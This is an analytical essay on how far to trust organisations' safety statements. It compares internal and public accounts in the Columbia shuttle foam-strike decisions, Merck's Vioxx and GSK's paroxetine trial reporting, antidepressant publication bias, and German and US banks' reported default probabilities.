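The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which was covered with reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. A similar formula, calibrated with ice, predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Only one of the team's scenarios had foam hitting a panel, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that a panel could survive foam strikes at up to 21 degrees, exactly the angle in that scenario. Motivated reasoning could explain the match, but the difference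 in density was also a legitimate reason to raise the limit. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the adjustment.

### Three requests for pictures

The US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and NASA and contractor staff asked for pictures three times. On January 17 the head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. On January 21 a contractor's manager, prompted by employees on the damage team, asked Lambert Austin, who ran the office that integrated the shuttle's systems. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

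Hale and Austin each contacted military officials without Ham's permission. When Austin told her on January 22, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the team analysing the strike. According to someone's notes, she reasoned that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

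Shortly before the Board reported, Wald and Schwartz (2003) wrote in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that Ham did not know of the three requests. In the Board's reconstruction, which is less favourable to her, she knew that somebody wanted pictures, though she has said she did not know that the damage team wanted them.

About an hour after the cancellation, Ham emailed Austin and another manager a statement she hoped to use, that foam from the tank was not dense enough ever to endanger the orbiter, and asked whether it was true. Austin's reply began "NO". He explained that NASA's reviews had always concluded that debris could cause a catastrophe, and he named the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. Ham, the decision-maker, therefore had this doubt in writing ten days before the accident. However, Austin was writing about foam in general, and Calvin Schomburg, a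 tile specialist whom managers trusted but who was not an expert on the carbon panels, was telling them to expect only a shallow gouge in this case.

When Rocha learned that the programme would not seek pictures, he drafted an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his managers of the safety posters that told staff to speak up. He showed a printout to a colleague but never sent the email, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day he turned down an offer to pursue the request through mission control, since he expected the same managers to refuse.

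The draft shows that Rocha seriously doubted anyone knew enough to call the wing safe, but not that he believed the damage was fatal. After talking to Boeing's analysts on January 26, he told his managers that even a strike near the landing gear door, a case he called "very serious", posed no safety-of-flight issue. He still thought that on January 24 they had given Ham the false impression that the analysis was complete.

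### The message to the crew

Late on January 23, the flight director Steve Stich emailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the foam strike in case a reporter asked. He called it "not even worth mentioning" and said that experts had reviewed the film and had no concern about damage to the tiles or panels. He wrote that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". According to Spaceflight Now's *Foam strike email to shuttle commander released* (2003), no reporter ever asked the crew about the strike.

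The damage team did not present its findings, which included possibly significant tile damage, until the next morning. Stich's message therefore misreported what the experts thought. He may well have believed it, because a colleague had told him two days earlier that the shuttle programme was not concerned. But he had also been copied that day on an email titled "Help with debris hit", which reported that the programme had declined outside pictures, so he had reason to suspect that somebody was worried. Most likely he was sincere but expressed more certainty than he had grounds for.

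### How the uncertainty disappeared

The warning that Crater was being used far outside its tested range disappeared within about an hour on January 24, as the analysis moved up through two briefings.

| Stage | What it conveyed |
|---|---|
| Crater calculation | Damage deeper than the tiles, from a program tested only on far smaller debris |
| Damage team's briefing, 40 minutes | No safety issue found; the size mismatch at the bottom of a slide |
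| Spoken summary to Ham's team, about 3 minutes | Uncertainty about the debris's size, angle and point of impact, but no warning about Crater's limits |
| Official minutes of Ham's meeting | No mention of the strike |

According to the slide's title, the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the program tended to overestimate damage. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, later suggested to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that a better title would have described the models as irrelevant.

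The conclusion also grew stronger as it was passed up to management. The engineers' limited analysis had not shown a safety issue. Don McCormack, who summarised their work for Ham's team, said the analysis "does not indicate" a potential for burn-through. Ham restated this as "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage". This shift from not finding a danger to ruling one out could have happened without anyone saying something they disbelieved.

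Managers had made it hard to find evidence of danger. A contractor's manager told the damage team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. The team needed the pictures to show that the damage might be dangerous, but had to show this before NASA would seek them. NASA normally required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but here they had to prove that it was unsafe.

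On January 27 an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that there was no safety issue. They all agreed, although they knew that most of Johnson Space Center's structural engineers still wanted pictures. His yes-or-no question did not reveal this doubt, but he probably would have uncovered it if he had asked for private probabilities, as Feynman did with the engine staff, or asked what further information they wanted.

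Worried engineers also filtered information. Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley centre, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group but shared the worst scenario only with his managers and selected engineers. None of these concerns reached Ham's team.

### What the managers believed

The Board concluded that shuttle managers did not, "on a fundamental level", believe that foam could critically damage the orbiter. The journalist Harwood, in *NASA Team Dismissed Foam Strike*, reached the same view from the meeting transcripts. The managers' behaviour supports this view. They sent the crew a video of the strike, which would be odd if they were hiding a danger. Ham also arranged for the crew's film to be delivered quickly after landing, mainly to prepare the case for the next launch, so she evidently expected Columbia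 to land.

The belief was poorly founded and probably also motivated. If managers had accepted that the strike was dangerous, they would have had to delay the next flight, for which Ham was a launch integration manager. They gave two reasons for not wanting pictures, that the wing was fine and that nobody could repair it anyway. The second reason matters only if the first might be wrong. They had not studied whether a repair was possible. At the Board's request, NASA later found that Atlantis could have been ready to launch by February 10 and that Columbia's crew could have survived until February 15. A rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had known about the damage by about the sixth day of the flight.

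The Board thought that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It blamed reliance on past success, barriers to communication and a safety organisation funded by the programmes it was supposed to check. This helps to explain why people in different offices gave the same reassurance with so little analysis, but it explains less well why the photo analysts in the same agency were alarmed on the first day. The Board's parallels with Challenger do not independently support Diane Vaughan's account of that accident because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the chapter that sets them out.

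### What an outsider could have seen

Reporters knew about the strike during the flight, but not about the argument over it. *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003) reports that NASA released Rocha's unsent protest on March 31, 2003. NASA released the meeting transcripts in July. But outsiders had older warnings. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits US government agencies, found that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. In 1999 a review team that NASA had set up warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. These warnings were good reasons to discount an assurance based on previous flights, though they could not show what managers believed about Columbia's last flight.

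A reporter could have learned more by asking when the damage analysis would be finished. The crew received its assurance on January 23, but the analysis team gave its main briefing on January 24 and completed the last case on January 26. An assurance given before an analysis is complete cannot be based on the finished results, whether or not the speaker believes it.

An outsider could also have asked whether NASA would accept pictures. On January 29 a senior official agreed to an offer of military help, but only at low priority, and the military took no pictures. This is weak evidence about sincerity, because a manager might refuse pictures either because they seemed unnecessary or for fear of what they would show. It does show that NASA's confidence did not depend on checking. Furniss reports testimony by the Board's chairman on another offer that NASA did not accept, and notes that nobody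 knows whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

### Reading the emails after the accident

The emails seem more prophetic to a reader who knows that the crew died. Anyone quoting Rocha's protest in a newspaper or lawsuit can easily leave out that he accepted the analysis four days later. The engineers worried mostly about the tiles and the landing gear door, and put less effort into the leading edge, where the hole was. Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003) explains that NASA's transcripts had little or no punctuation and that the site's editors added their own, so a reader cannot always tell whether Ham was asking a question or stating a conclusion.

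Hindsight affected the Board as well. One chapter of its report calls the foam loss on STS-112 a "strong signal" in retrospect, while the next describes foam strikes as a weak signal that managers overlooked. Foam strikes probably looked more like a weak signal before the accident, when foam had come off on most flights and every orbiter it hit had landed safely.

To judge how alarming an email was, a reader needs to know how often engineers wrote similar ones before safe landings. Suppose, for illustration, that they wrote such emails on 20% of safe flights and 90% of flights that ended in disaster. The shuttle's overall loss rate was about 1 in 68, so a worried email would raise the chance of disaster from about 1.5% to about 6%. A well-informed reader in January 2003 could reasonably have expected Columbia to land safely. But a 6% chance of losing seven people was ample reason to photograph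 the shuttle, even though nobody yet knew how the flight would end.

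## Drug companies' internal analyses and public safety statements

A drug company usually describes the same clinical trial more than once. Its statisticians analyse the results for their colleagues, its regulatory staff report them to an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors read about them in journals and press releases. An outsider who obtains two of these versions can check whether the company expressed more confidence to one audience than to another.

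### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as an arthritis drug that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, one of the older drugs. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. When the New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000, the article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The researchers later explained that the other three happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems.

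VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Both explanations were biologically plausible. Naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump into clots. Vioxx blocks an enzyme that drives inflammation, but that enzyme also helps the body make a substance that prevents clots. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents fewer than half. But with only 24 heart attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 40% to 93%, and the best results for aspirin fall just inside that range. The naproxen explanation was therefore unlikely, but the data did not rule it out.

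On March 9, 2000, Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, emailed colleagues about the first results. He wrote that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and "mechanism based", meaning that the way Vioxx worked caused them, as the company had worried it might. He also thought the problem was rare and Vioxx was a great drug. Less than three weeks later, Merck announced the results and attributed the difference to naproxen. In May 2001 it issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx".

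In a September 2001 warning letter to Merck, the FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of VIGOR. The agency accepted that naproxen might explain the gap, but objected that Merck's promotion did not tell doctors that this was only a hypothesis, or that Vioxx itself might cause clots. The FDA's complaint was therefore about how much confidence Merck had expressed, regardless of which explanation was right.

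Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Naproxen could not explain that result, because the comparison group took a placebo. Thousands of lawsuits followed and made Merck's internal documents public.

### Three counts of the deaths

Some of those documents concern two trials that tested whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares what Merck's statisticians found about deaths in these trials with what the company told the FDA and what journals published. Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck, which is a reason for some caution, but the paper relies only on public documents.

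The table gives deaths on Vioxx against deaths on placebo. Across the two trials, each group had about 1,070 people.

| Version | Trial in Alzheimer's disease | Trial in mild cognitive impairment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 v 3 | 21 v 9 | 34 v 12 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 v 8 | 15 v 9 | 29 v 17 |
| Main counts in journals, 2004 and 2005 | 9 v 2 | 24 v 15 | 33 v 17 |

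The internal analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, which counts participants in their assigned group even if they stop taking the drug. It found that Vioxx roughly tripled the death rate (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). The report to the FDA said that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

The internal analysis and the report to the FDA both count 46 deaths, but not all the same ones. For the trial in Alzheimer's patients, the report counted deaths for three months after the trial ended, while the internal analysis stopped after 14 days. This longer window added one death to the Vioxx count and five to the placebo count. For the other trial, the report used a shorter window than the internal analysis, ending 14 days after a patient's last dose, which removed six deaths from the Vioxx count and none from the placebo count. Both changes narrowed the gap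 between Vioxx and placebo. A simple significance test gives p ≈ 0.001 for the internal totals and p ≈ 0.07 for the totals sent to the FDA, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

If each choice of window was equally likely to make Vioxx look safer or more dangerous, both would favour the drug by chance about one time in four, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of intent. The trials' plan provides stronger evidence, because it called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety. Merck's statisticians had done that analysis three months earlier, but the company sent the FDA something else. Psaty and Kronmal concede that counting only deaths during treatment can detect harm better if a drug is dangerous only while people take it. However, it can also miss deaths among people who stopped because the drug was making them ill.

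The FDA noticed the excess of deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the independent monitors of the unfinished trial knew about the deaths and whether they thought it ethical to continue. Merck replied that the trial had no safety monitoring board, and that it had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites about the deaths because it did not believe that anyone had identified a safety issue. It called the differences small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

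That is hard to reconcile with slides that Merck circulated for an internal meeting on November 6. The slides combined the two trials with a third, which Merck had stopped early, and showed a risk of death on Vioxx about 2.6 times that on placebo (p = 0.001). Counting only deaths during treatment still gave a ratio of 2.4 (p = 0.015). Someone who had seen the slides could still have doubted that Vioxx was to blame, perhaps because the deaths had many different causes, but could hardly have thought that chance was the best explanation for the numbers. The documents do not establish that the people who wrote the reply had seen the slides.

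The trial in mild cognitive impairment went on for about two more years, during which another 20 people in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. The journal articles contained no statistical tests of the deaths and called Vioxx "generally well tolerated". The 2005 article separately mentioned 22 deaths after patients stopped treatment, 17 of them in the Vioxx group. Adding these to the main count gives 41 deaths in the Vioxx group and 20 in the placebo group (p ≈ 0.005).

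Merck said that the criticisms were "false, misleading" or lacked context (American Medical News, 2008), and that it had provided complete mortality data. The 2003 submission may well have been complete, but critics object mainly to what the company said in 2001, while patients were still taking the drug.

### What Merck believed about naproxen

Scolnick's email shows that a very senior person at Merck at first blamed Vioxx for the heart attacks. It doesn't show what he thought 14 months later, when the press release came out. Merck later argued that the email was a first reaction, and that he changed his mind because Vioxx had looked no worse than placebo in other trials. That would have been a reasonable ground. A combined analysis of 23 trials, published in November 2001 with five Merck employees among its authors, also found no excess of heart attacks and strokes over placebo, which helped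 make the naproxen explanation credible. But the analysis included the two Alzheimer's trials, in which Merck's own statisticians had found a tripled death rate, and, as Psaty and Kronmal point out, it did not report the total deaths in those trials.

Merck also kept running long trials against placebo, which could have refuted the naproxen explanation, and one of them eventually did. A company that was sure its drug caused heart attacks would have had good reason to avoid them. Merck's decision to run them is some evidence of sincerity, though not very strong, because the trials could also have led to new uses for the drug.

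Many people at Merck probably did believe the naproxen explanation, but their belief was probably motivated. They adopted it within weeks, it cleared a very valuable product, and it required naproxen to work at least as well as aspirin at its best. If they thought the explanation was only probably right, the press release overstated their confidence by announcing a "favorable" safety profile without mentioning the alternative. Shareholders later sued over whether Merck had believed its own statements about naproxen. Merck's reply to the FDA about deaths looks worse than the motivated belief or the press release, because the naproxen explanation offered no excuse for it.

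An independent monitoring board would probably have revealed the problem years earlier, and Psaty and Kronmal think it would have stopped the trial. The analysis that the trial plan specified already existed in 2001, so the FDA could also have asked for it then.

### A memo about what to publish

The Merck documents show what the company knew, but not why it chose the figures it gave the FDA. For paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat, an internal memo gives a reason. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the drug on depressed adolescents in Study 329. The trial ran in the United States from 1993 to 1996 and compared paroxetine with a placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant.

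The plan for Study 329 named two primary outcomes, the main measures for judging whether the drug worked. They were the change in patients' scores on a depression scale and the share of patients who improved by a set amount. Paroxetine did slightly better than placebo on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. It did better on some other measures. For example, 63% of patients taking it were largely free of symptoms at the end, against 46% on placebo (p = 0.019).

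In 1998 the company's medical affairs team wrote a position paper on this trial and a second one, which had also found no benefit. CMAJ (2004), the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, obtained the document. The team judged the results too weak to support an application for approval in adolescents and advised the company to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit commercial damage. They wrote that the company would publish the positive data from Study 329, and that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work.

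The article on Study 329, published in the Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". But the next year, the FDA's reviewer called Study 329 "a failed trial" in *Clinical Review* (Mosholder, 2002) and found that all three of the company's trials in depressed children and adolescents had missed their primary outcomes.

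The psychiatrist David Healy, a longstanding critic who worked on a later reanalysis of the trial, says that GSK itself told the FDA that all three were negative. Healy (2026) also writes in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* that when the company first analysed the data in November 1997, staff thought they had a good result and told the academic investigators so. Another branch of the company wrote the 1998 paper. Some of the people behind the published claim may therefore have sincerely believed, based on the secondary measures, that the drug worked.

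The memo is still very direct evidence of strategic confidence. Its writers objected to an unfavourable statement because of its effect on sales, and did not argue that it was untrue. Even if they privately believed in the drug, they were choosing how confident to sound for an audience. GSK's spokeswoman told CMAJ that the memo drew "an inappropriate conclusion" and did not fit the facts, and that the company had communicated its safety and efficacy data to doctors. The memo also does not prove what the article's 22 authors believed three years later. McHenry and Jureidini argue from litigation documents that a ghostwriter produced the article and that the company kept control of its message, but the named authors deny the ghostwriting.

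In defending its conduct, GSK says its British label advised against using the drug in children because nobody had established that it was safe and effective for them. If so, GSK gave British doctors yet another version, which was more accurate than the journal article.

In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis based on the original trial documents. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* quotes its main finding, that paroxetine did no better than placebo on "any prespecified primary or secondary outcome". This suggests that the favourable results came from measures the plan had not named. The researchers also reclassified some side effects, which *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* says was possible because they had the original case report forms for 34% of the 275 participants and could see where the company had recorded suicidal behaviour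 under a milder label such as "mood lability". The University of Adelaide's *Recommended reading* (2025) says that the 2001 article described 6 adolescents as emotionally labile, while the reanalysis counted 13 who became suicidal.

The journal took no action for another ten years, although GSK had agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, some of which concerned its promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and its part in the article. On September 30, 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher, the journal attached an expression of concern to the article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports a complaint that the notice does not specify the concerns. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article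 counts as a consumer good (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). In July 2026, Healy wrote that the journal had still not retracted the article.

His post also quotes a summary of the trial on GSK's French website. According to the summary, the support for paroxetine came mainly from secondary measures, and the benefit on the primary measures was modest and not statistically significant. Someone could have written that in 2001 and still sincerely believed in the drug.

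### Seventy-four trials in two versions

Vioxx and Study 329 became famous because they were scandals, so they are weak evidence of how often the versions differ. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, systematically compared the versions for 12 antidepressants. They collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, and searched for matching journal articles. Companies must report all of their mid- and late-stage trials of a new drug to the FDA to get it approved, so the reviews also cover trials that no journal published.

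The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the data, counts 23 unpublished trials, so 51 were published, and 94% of 51 is 48. Only 37 of these 48 can be trials that the FDA judged positive, because, as *Effectiveness of antidepressants* notes, one of the 38 positive trials was never published. The gap therefore comes from 11 articles that presented as positive a trial the FDA had not judged positive, and from 22 other trials without a positive verdict that were never published.

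A doctor who read an article reporting a positive trial could therefore be about 77% sure (37 out of 48) that the FDA agreed. But anyone who took the whole published record at face value would have thought that antidepressants almost never failed a trial. The drugs also looked better than placebo in the FDA's data, but their apparent benefit was smaller than in the journals, by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% for nefazodone.

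These figures do not show that anyone lied. Brain Blogger's *Publication Bias in Reporting Drug Efficacy* (2008) stresses that the study aimed to measure a bias, not to establish wrongdoing. Researchers in every field tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, a habit that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who co-wrote the study, named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Editors may also have rejected dull results. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA are harder to explain this way, because somebody had to choose which outcome to present as the main one.

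### What a difference between versions can prove

A company that gives regulators and doctors different accounts of a drug's safety cannot claim it didn't know the less favourable one. This matters most when ignorance would otherwise be a good excuse, as it might have been for senior NASA officials who said they had never heard about the O-rings. The company can still say that the people who wrote the public statement did not know, so it helps to find out who saw each account.

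A difference between what a company tells the FDA and what it tells psychiatrists does not reveal which version it believes. Whatever it believes, a company has reasons to be careful with the FDA, because the agency can examine the data and refuse approval. The two versions may also be answers to different questions. The FDA asks whether a trial succeeded on the outcome chosen in advance, while a psychiatrist may ask whether patients seemed to get better. A company can answer no to the first question and sincerely answer yes to the second.

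The direction of the differences is more informative than their existence. Honest mistakes and differences of method should sometimes make a drug look worse to doctors than to the regulator, so if nearly all the differences make it look better, something is selecting for them. That could be motivated belief as easily as calculation, since an analyst who is convinced that a drug works will find the favourable outcome more meaningful. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs evidence of the reason for the choice, such as the paroxetine memo.

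Matching internal and public versions prove even less, because an organisation can repeat the same unfounded number to everyone, as NASA managers did with 1 in 100,000. Outsiders can also compare the versions only if they can see both, which redaction may prevent. AI developers, for example, redact some of their published risk reports.

### How trial registration changed the check

Psaty and Kronmal needed a lawsuit to see Merck's internal analysis, and Turner's group needed the FDA's reviews. Trial registration lets anyone do part of this checking. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to list a trial and its main outcomes in a public registry as a condition of publication. A 2007 US law extended registration to most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and required companies to post the results in a public database. Outsiders can now see that a trial exists before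 its results are known, and can later ask what happened to it.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. They still exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit, but by half as much as they had for the older ones.

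The paper's list of trials gives a rough idea of what registration contributed. Of the 30 trials, 22 have a registry number, and all 22 were published in a journal. Only 2 of the 8 without a number were published, and the FDA had judged the other 6 negative. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because five of the unpublished trials concern a single drug, vilazodone, and the unregistered trials may mostly be older ones from a time when companies published less anyway.

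Registration also did not guarantee accurate reporting. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had registry numbers, but their published results were statistically significant while the FDA's results were not. In a more recent dispute over the antidepressant Auvelity, *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the American Journal of Psychiatry published one of the drug's trials as clearly positive although the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy spent more than 200 hours reading regulatory, trial and legal documents to make the comparison. Outsiders can therefore do this check, but few doctors will have time to do it before writing a prescription.

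## Risk figures that banks report to their regulators

When a drug company tells its regulator one thing and doctors another, it can be hard to know which version it believes. A bank that estimates a loan's risk for its regulator gives further evidence of what it believes through the interest rate it charges on that loan, because it loses money if the rate is too low.

### Why a low estimate saves money

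Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually find capital expensive, so they prefer to hold less of it. Under the first international rules, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 1988, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company without collateral, however risky the company was.

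The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks replace this flat charge with one based on their own risk models, if supervisors approved the models. The most important input is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will fail to meet its debts within the next year. A lower PD means a lower capital requirement. At a PD of 0.38%, which was typical for German company loans, a bank needed about €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, compared with €6.09 at a PD of 0.54%. On €10 billion of such loans, reporting the lower PD would reduce the required capital by about €90 million.

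Nobody can tell from a single loan whether a default probability of 0.38% or 0.54% was right, since the borrower either defaults or doesn't. Supervisors therefore have to judge whole models, and a large bank may have more than 100 of them with thousands of parameters.

### Lower reported risk at a higher price

Supervisors in Germany approved the new models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the 45 banks that chose this approach had some loans whose capital requirement depended on the banks' own estimates of the probability of default (PDs) and others whose models were still waiting for approval. The banks reported PDs for both groups. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to compare the banks' estimates with what happened to the loans between 2008 and 2012.

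| Loans from the same 45 banks | Average reported PD | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital depends on the bank's PD | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Capital does not yet depend on it | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

On average, the banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate saved them capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans if the formula had used actual default rates.

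The two groups of borrowers might have differed in some way that biased the models' estimates. To rule this out, the study also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's capital depended on its estimate. For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. A company's true PD is the same whichever bank estimates it, because a default on one loan usually triggers a default on the others. Yet the loans with the lower reported PDs carried interest rates about 1 to 2 percentage points higher.

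An honest forecasting error doesn't easily explain this. Even if the 2009 recession caused more defaults than the models predicted, it would have affected both groups of loans, and the gap persisted through the recovery. The error was also larger where banks had more to gain from reporting a low PD. For the same company, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a PD about 2% lower. The error was proportionally largest for the quarter of loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in PD lowers the capital requirement most. Banks reported an average PD of 0.06% for these loans, but 0.53% of them defaulted.

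Part of this last pattern would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts many of the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But honest errors of this kind should also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and the banks' estimates were too low in all four groups.

### Price as evidence of belief

A lender that underestimates risk when it sets a price will lose money on average, and one that overestimates it will lose customers to cheaper rivals. Prices are therefore better evidence of belief than reports to a regulator, where a low estimate brings an immediate benefit. (Trades by financial insiders can reveal beliefs in a similar way.)

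The simplest way to price a loan's default risk is to multiply its probability of default (PD) by the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose in a default. If that share is 45%, a standard assumption in the Basel formula, a PD of 1% adds 0.45 percentage points to the interest rate the bank needs, and a PD of 3% adds 1.35 points. An outsider who knows the bank's other costs can calculate the PD implied by the interest rate it charges.

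By this calculation, an extra 1 to 2 percentage points of interest would compensate for an extra 2.2 to 4.4 points of PD, but actual defaults in the German data exceeded the reported PDs by only about 0.8 points on average. The difference in interest rates probably reflects other things as well, such as larger expected losses after a default or customers who could not easily switch banks. The German evidence is also limited because the comparison within companies rests on only 1,677 observations, and the researchers had to infer the interest rates from loan balances and companies' accounts.

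A loan's PD did not change significantly when its portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks did not simply mark down their old loans. The underestimation was worse for loans granted just after the reform than for those granted just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Staff may have left unfavourable impressions of new borrowers out of the models. Behn and colleagues think banks exploited their discretion, but do not allege outright fraud.

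The winner's curse is a more innocent possible explanation. If several banks honestly estimate a company's risk, and the most optimistic one wins the business by offering the best terms, the estimates attached to actual loans will be too low on average, even though no bank deliberately lowered them. This probably happened to some extent, but a bank that won business through sincere optimism should have charged less interest, not more.

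Another possibility is that the approved models were too rigid. Loan officers could adjust prices freely, but frequently overriding a model's PD attracted the supervisor's attention. In that case, those who set prices knew about a risk that those who ran the model had missed, and neither group was insincere. However, the mismatch between reported risk and actual losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. If rigidity were the cause, it should have been smaller.

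On balance, the interest rates are good evidence that somebody in these banks thought the loans were riskier than the reports implied, but weaker evidence that the people who signed the reports thought so. The supervisors could not have compared the rates with the reports because they did not see the rates on individual loans, but asking for them would have been an easy check.

### Several banks' estimates for one borrower

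Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, each shared by a group of banks. US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the same borrower's probability of default (PD) at the same time, so they can spot an unusually optimistic bank without waiting for defaults. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these reports to compare 15 very large banks on loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

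The most optimistic bank's estimates of the probability of default (PD) were on average 25% below the median estimate for the same loan, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median PD of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about 1 percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement on a typical loan by about a third.

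Incompetence would make estimates inaccurate, but not obviously lower at banks that are short of capital. A bolder attitude to risk is a better rival explanation, since a bank that worries less about risk might both hold less capital and sincerely report lower PDs. Plosser and Santos tested this by comparing each bank with itself over time, and found that when a bank's capital ratio fell, its estimates still fell relative to its peers'. The link with capital was also stronger for privately held borrowers, where outsiders know less and a bank has more room for judgement.

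The study also compared banks' reported probabilities of default (PDs) with the interest rates they charged. Banks with less capital charged more interest per point of reported PD, as expected if they understated risk in their reports but not in their prices. Their PDs also explained less of the variation in their interest rates, so they seem to have priced loans using information they left out of the reports. A bank that was sincerely relaxed about risk would have had no reason to do this. However, only eight banks had enough matched loans for this test, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

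The two studies also disagree about which loans have the most underreporting. Behn and colleagues found the most on the safest loans, and their explanation is that a small reduction in reported risk saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks underreported risk more on risky loans, and their explanation is that a risky loan needs a larger reduction to save the same amount. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a motive to save capital can explain either pattern, finding one of them is weak evidence for that motive. The link between underreporting and low capital is more convincing because it appears in both studies.

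Banks can also disagree honestly about a loan's probability of default (PD). Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute differences between banks' PDs for the same loan partly to the banks' credit models and private information and partly to their incentives. Plosser and Santos measured only how banks differed from each other, so their results do not show whose estimates were accurate. Their comparison would also miss any shading that was the same at every bank.

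### Counting breaches of a loss limit

Regulators have used a different measure, called value at risk, for the shares, bonds and currencies that a bank trades. Value at risk is a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely. A one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only 1 trading day in 100. The measure doesn't estimate how much more the bank would lose on such a day.

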